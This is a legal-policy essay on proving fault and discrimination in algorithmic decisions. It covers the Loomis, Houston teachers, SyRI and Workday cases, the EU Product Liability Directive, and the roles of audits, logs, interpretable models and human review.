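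Fault is harder to prove when the mistake comes from the model itself. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) points out that opacity may make all of a system's errors unforeseeable, and negligence law generally requires people to guard only against harm they could foresee. A claimant could reply that anyone who uses such a model can foresee that it will make some mistakes, even without knowing which, so a court can still ask whether a careful bank would have used it without further checks.

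*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) concludes that explanations usually cannot show conclusively that an algorithm caused a specific harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and found that proof could remain very difficult even if the defendant handed over its documentation, training data and logs. One reason is that a claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident, and an explanation of what the existing system did is not evidence of how another design would have performed.

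American courts faced a similar problem with manufactured goods. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), injured people often could not prove what a manufacturer had done wrong, so from the mid-twentieth century tort law reduced or removed the need to prove it. The paper considers strict liability a possible approach to AI too, though it notes that most areas of tort law have not moved in that direction.

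### Why discrimination seldom shows in one case

A single explanation can sometimes prove direct discrimination. If changing only the race recorded in an applicant's file changes the result, race affected the decision. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, this test doesn't require knowing how the model works internally.

The test fails when the model has no field for race but other inputs stand in for it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half of them from an ethnic minority. The bank's model has data on where each applicant lives but not on their ethnicity. It approves 40% of applicants from the north of the city and 80% of those from elsewhere, whatever their ethnicity.

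| | Live in the north | Live elsewhere | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 400 | 100 | 240 | 48% |
| Majority | 100 | 400 | 360 | 72% |

The attribution for ethnicity is correctly zero for every applicant, because the model never used ethnicity. A minority woman in the north who is refused may learn that her district counted against her. But the model treats her majority neighbours the same way, so nothing in her own case points to ethnicity. The gap between approval rates of 48% and 72% appears only when somebody counts the approvals in each group.

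Ethnicity can receive an attribution of zero even when the model uses it, if the bank compares the applicant with a reference person of the same ethnicity.

The gap does not settle whether the bank broke the law. Under EU equality law, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The bank would have an argument if people in the north defaulted more often than people elsewhere with the same income and debts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that in some areas of American law, including employment and housing, statistics like these can be enough to make the defendant explain itself. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to avoid enforcing such claims as far as possible, but it could not repeal the statutes that private claimants rely on.

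Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn that statistics cannot assign blame for a particular decision. Software has an advantage over a loan officer here, because engineers can change one input and rerun it. The model refused 300 of the 500 applicants from the north. Suppose engineers give all 500 a neutral district and rerun the model, which now approves 300 of them, including the 200 it had approved before. The district therefore made the difference in 100 of the 300 refusals. The statistics showed that the district was a suspect input, and the rerun explains each decision well enough to identify the 100 applicants it harmed.

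Counting approvals by ethnicity requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. American lenders generally may not ask about it for ordinary consumer loans, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would instead let organisations collect protected traits, provided they use them only to check the system.

### How courts have dealt with opaque scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. When ruling out probation, the sentencing judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The judge imposed sentences totalling six years in confinement and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the tool's maker kept its weights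 secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate, and that the scores were based on group data and took account of his sex.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's challenge to his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his COMPAS scores, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also given other grounds and said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS at sentencing.

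The court restricted how judges use COMPAS. They may not rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is, and they must state independent grounds for the sentence. Reports must warn judges, among other things, that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

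Loomis could check the answers used for his COMPAS score, but not how the score was calculated from them. Because the calculation was secret, the two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, yet the court held that its use of gender promoted accuracy. An explanation of the scores might have resolved that disagreement, but it probably would not have won Loomis a new hearing, since the court relied so heavily on the sentencing judge's other grounds for the sentence.

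Houston's school district hired the software company SAS to score teachers by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs, and the teachers asked a federal court to forbid dismissals based on the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the district did not have the algorithm and had never audited the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district would not promptly correct a mistake it found in one teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change everyone else's score.

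The court followed an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and a general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The court let the teachers' claim of an unfair procedure go to trial. It added that the right remedy for such a policy was to overturn it, "while leaving the trade secrets intact." The case was settled, and according to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

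Both the Wisconsin judge and the Houston district maintained that the score was only one factor. The Texas court did not believe the district, which aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. But the teachers won only on their claim that they could not check the calculation. Their argument that the scores were a poor measure of teaching failed because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods.

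The Dutch SyRI case concerned a whole system rather than one person's score. SyRI combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind it breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government refused to disclose how SyRI drew its inferences, and that the court was not persuaded this secrecy was necessary. According to a University of Antwerp summary, the central problem was too little insight into the risk indicators and the model. The court also considered whether the legislation sufficiently limited the amount of data and the purposes it was used for, according to a translated passage that Bouter (2020) quotes.

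In both SyRI and Loomis, secrecy counted against the side that had the burden of proof. In SyRI, the state had to justify interfering with people's privacy, and nobody had to prove that the system had wrongly flagged them. In Loomis, the defendant had to prove that his judge had relied on an improper factor.

A more recent American case shows that claimants can begin a case without any explanation of the software's decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over 40 alleged that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, because they shared the question of whether the software had disadvantaged them. The court did not decide that question.

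### When the law presumes what a claimant cannot prove

The EU has changed who bears the consequences of opacity for one class of claims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws to implement the directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

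The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps her do it. Suppose a pump with machine-learning software gives a patient too much insulin. Her claim could proceed like this:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and may require a form that is easy to understand.
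2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also does so if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. A missing log can be such a breach if the law required one.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
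4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.

According to the directive's preamble, a claimant can benefit from the last step without explaining how an AI system works or why it makes proof harder. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it may need to show what its software did and why, which gives it a reason to make the system explainable. It also has a reason not to, because it escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and this may be easier to argue about a model nobody understands.

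The directive does not help the loan applicant, because it compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. Its preamble states that purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to liability.

The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped her more, since it dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence, and in some cases presume that a proven fault had caused the harm. But the European Commission withdrew it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025. The Commission expected no agreement on the proposal and said it would consider a new one or a different approach.

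*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* argues that the proposal would probably not have uncovered much discrimination. The proposal limited the evidence to whether an operator had met the AI Act's technical requirements, such as human oversight and documentation, so courts would have examined compliance rather than what the algorithm had caused. The criticism is fair, but a claimant who can prove that a risk assessment is missing is still better off than one who can prove nothing. Claimants now depend on national law, which differs between countries.

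### When the provider has the evidence

Houston's school district had to defend scores that it could not calculate. Jankov and Piernot explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that many deployers are in the same position. A decision may depend on a model from one company, data from another and settings chosen by a third. The deployer's records often show the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved or the threshold applied to the result.

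This can defeat even the simple test of changing one fact and running the model again. Suppose the bank rents its model, the provider replaces it in June, and an applicant refused in May sues in September. If nobody kept the May version, the rerun shows how a different model would have treated her.

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice avoided part of this problem by placing the duty on the company that had calculated the score. The Product Liability Directive also covers providers, because they count as manufacturers. But a defendant need only disclose evidence at its disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A bank can protect itself by contract, for example by requiring the provider to keep old versions and rerun them on request. A large bank could probably insist on this, but a small credit union might have to accept the provider's standard terms.

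The Texas court's approach seems right for these cases. A vendor may keep its system secret, but a deployer that chose the system cannot use that secrecy to excuse treating people unfairly. If the deployer loses when it cannot produce the evidence, it has a reason to ask for that evidence before signing the contract.

### Other ways to hold a decision-maker to account

The most direct response to unfaithful explanations is to use interpretable models, which do not need a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin made the case for them in 2019, arguing that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two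 or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check such a prediction in a minute and see exactly how it used his sex.

In credit, too, Rudin's team has built interpretable models that perform about as well as black boxes. But a readable rule can still be bad. A scorecard that deducted points for living in the north would produce the same gap in approvals as the black box, and the applicant would still need statistics to detect that gap. Short rules also work less well for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little.

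Outcome testing, in which an auditor compares a system's results across groups, reveals patterns that individual explanations miss. The auditor needs access to the results and has to choose what to compare. The Wisconsin court cited an analysis of about 10,000 Florida defendants, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The tool's maker disputed the analysis. Two sides can disagree in this way even if both have counted correctly. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a bank refuses would have defaulted, and 10% of those it approves will default.

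| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Refused | 200 | 600 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 80 | 240 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 10% | 40% |

The bank can truthfully claim that refused applicants pose the same risk in both groups, even though it is four times as likely to refuse good borrowers in group B as those in group A. The auditor can provide these figures, but a legislature or court has to decide which of them matters. In practice, the auditor would also have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

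A duty to audit can achieve little if organisations decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them. New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers there and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide that it did not cover their tools.

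Logs and documentation preserve the evidence that a later explanation depends on, although even a complete log of what happened can't establish whether it was acceptable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor can often give reasons for a diagnosis months afterwards, whereas an AI system keeps no record unless someone designs it to. They note that courts can already deal with missing records, for example by drawing conclusions against the party that should have kept them. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but for credit scoring this duty now starts only in December 2027. Six months may be too short for someone who discovers the problem late.

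A human reviewer can consider facts that the model lacked, such as a new employment contract, and can give a reason the bank is willing to defend. Whether reviewers do this is doubtful, given how often people in experiments follow wrong advice. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide that oversight. One check is how often reviewers disagree with the software. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to depart from COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If a bank's officers almost never overturn a refusal, a court would have reason to suspect that their review is a formality.

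Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy" because a right to an explanation leaves individuals to police systems they have neither the time nor the expertise to understand. In 2017 they looked for better tools elsewhere in the GDPR, including the right to have data erased, certification schemes and data protection impact assessments. An assessment can lead to a decision not to use a system, or to use it only for some purposes. Such limits protect people who never complain, as in the SyRI case. But they can also rule out uses that would have done more good than harm, and they depend on enforcement. The Wisconsin court, for example, forbade judges to base the severity of a sentence on COMPAS, but a judge who has seen a high score may not be able to tell how much it influenced the sentence.

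### What explanation can still prove

Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered several of these alternatives and still recommended explanation for many disputes. They thought statistics worked best where people could define a bad outcome in advance and wait for enough cases to accumulate. Mathematical guarantees, such as those behind encryption, require a completely specified problem, and few legal problems can be specified that way. Explanation suits decisions where the aims are hard to specify and the inputs may be wrong. The applicant with someone else's €8,000 debt is an example, because an audit of average results might never reveal her case.

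Their argument is strongest when a claimant already suspects that a particular fact decided her case. She can then ask whether it did, and the bank can answer by rerunning the model without revealing how it works. They acknowledged that an explanation system struggles when the relevant factor emerges only during a lawsuit. If nobody recorded applicants' ages, for example, the system cannot identify which inputs stood in for age. They suggested that the parties might then agree on a substitute measure or use evidence other than explanation.

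They also proposed treating the explanation system as separate from the model and measuring how often the two agree. A regulator could require agreement in, say, 95% of cases. For a bank that refuses 10,000 people a year, this would allow up to 500 explanations that did not predict the refusal. The bank could find them by comparing the two results for each applicant, and have an officer look at those files. However, agreement on the result is weak evidence that the explanation gives the model's actual reason. An explanation that cites an applicant's debts could correctly predict her refusal even if the model had refused her because of her friends' defaults.
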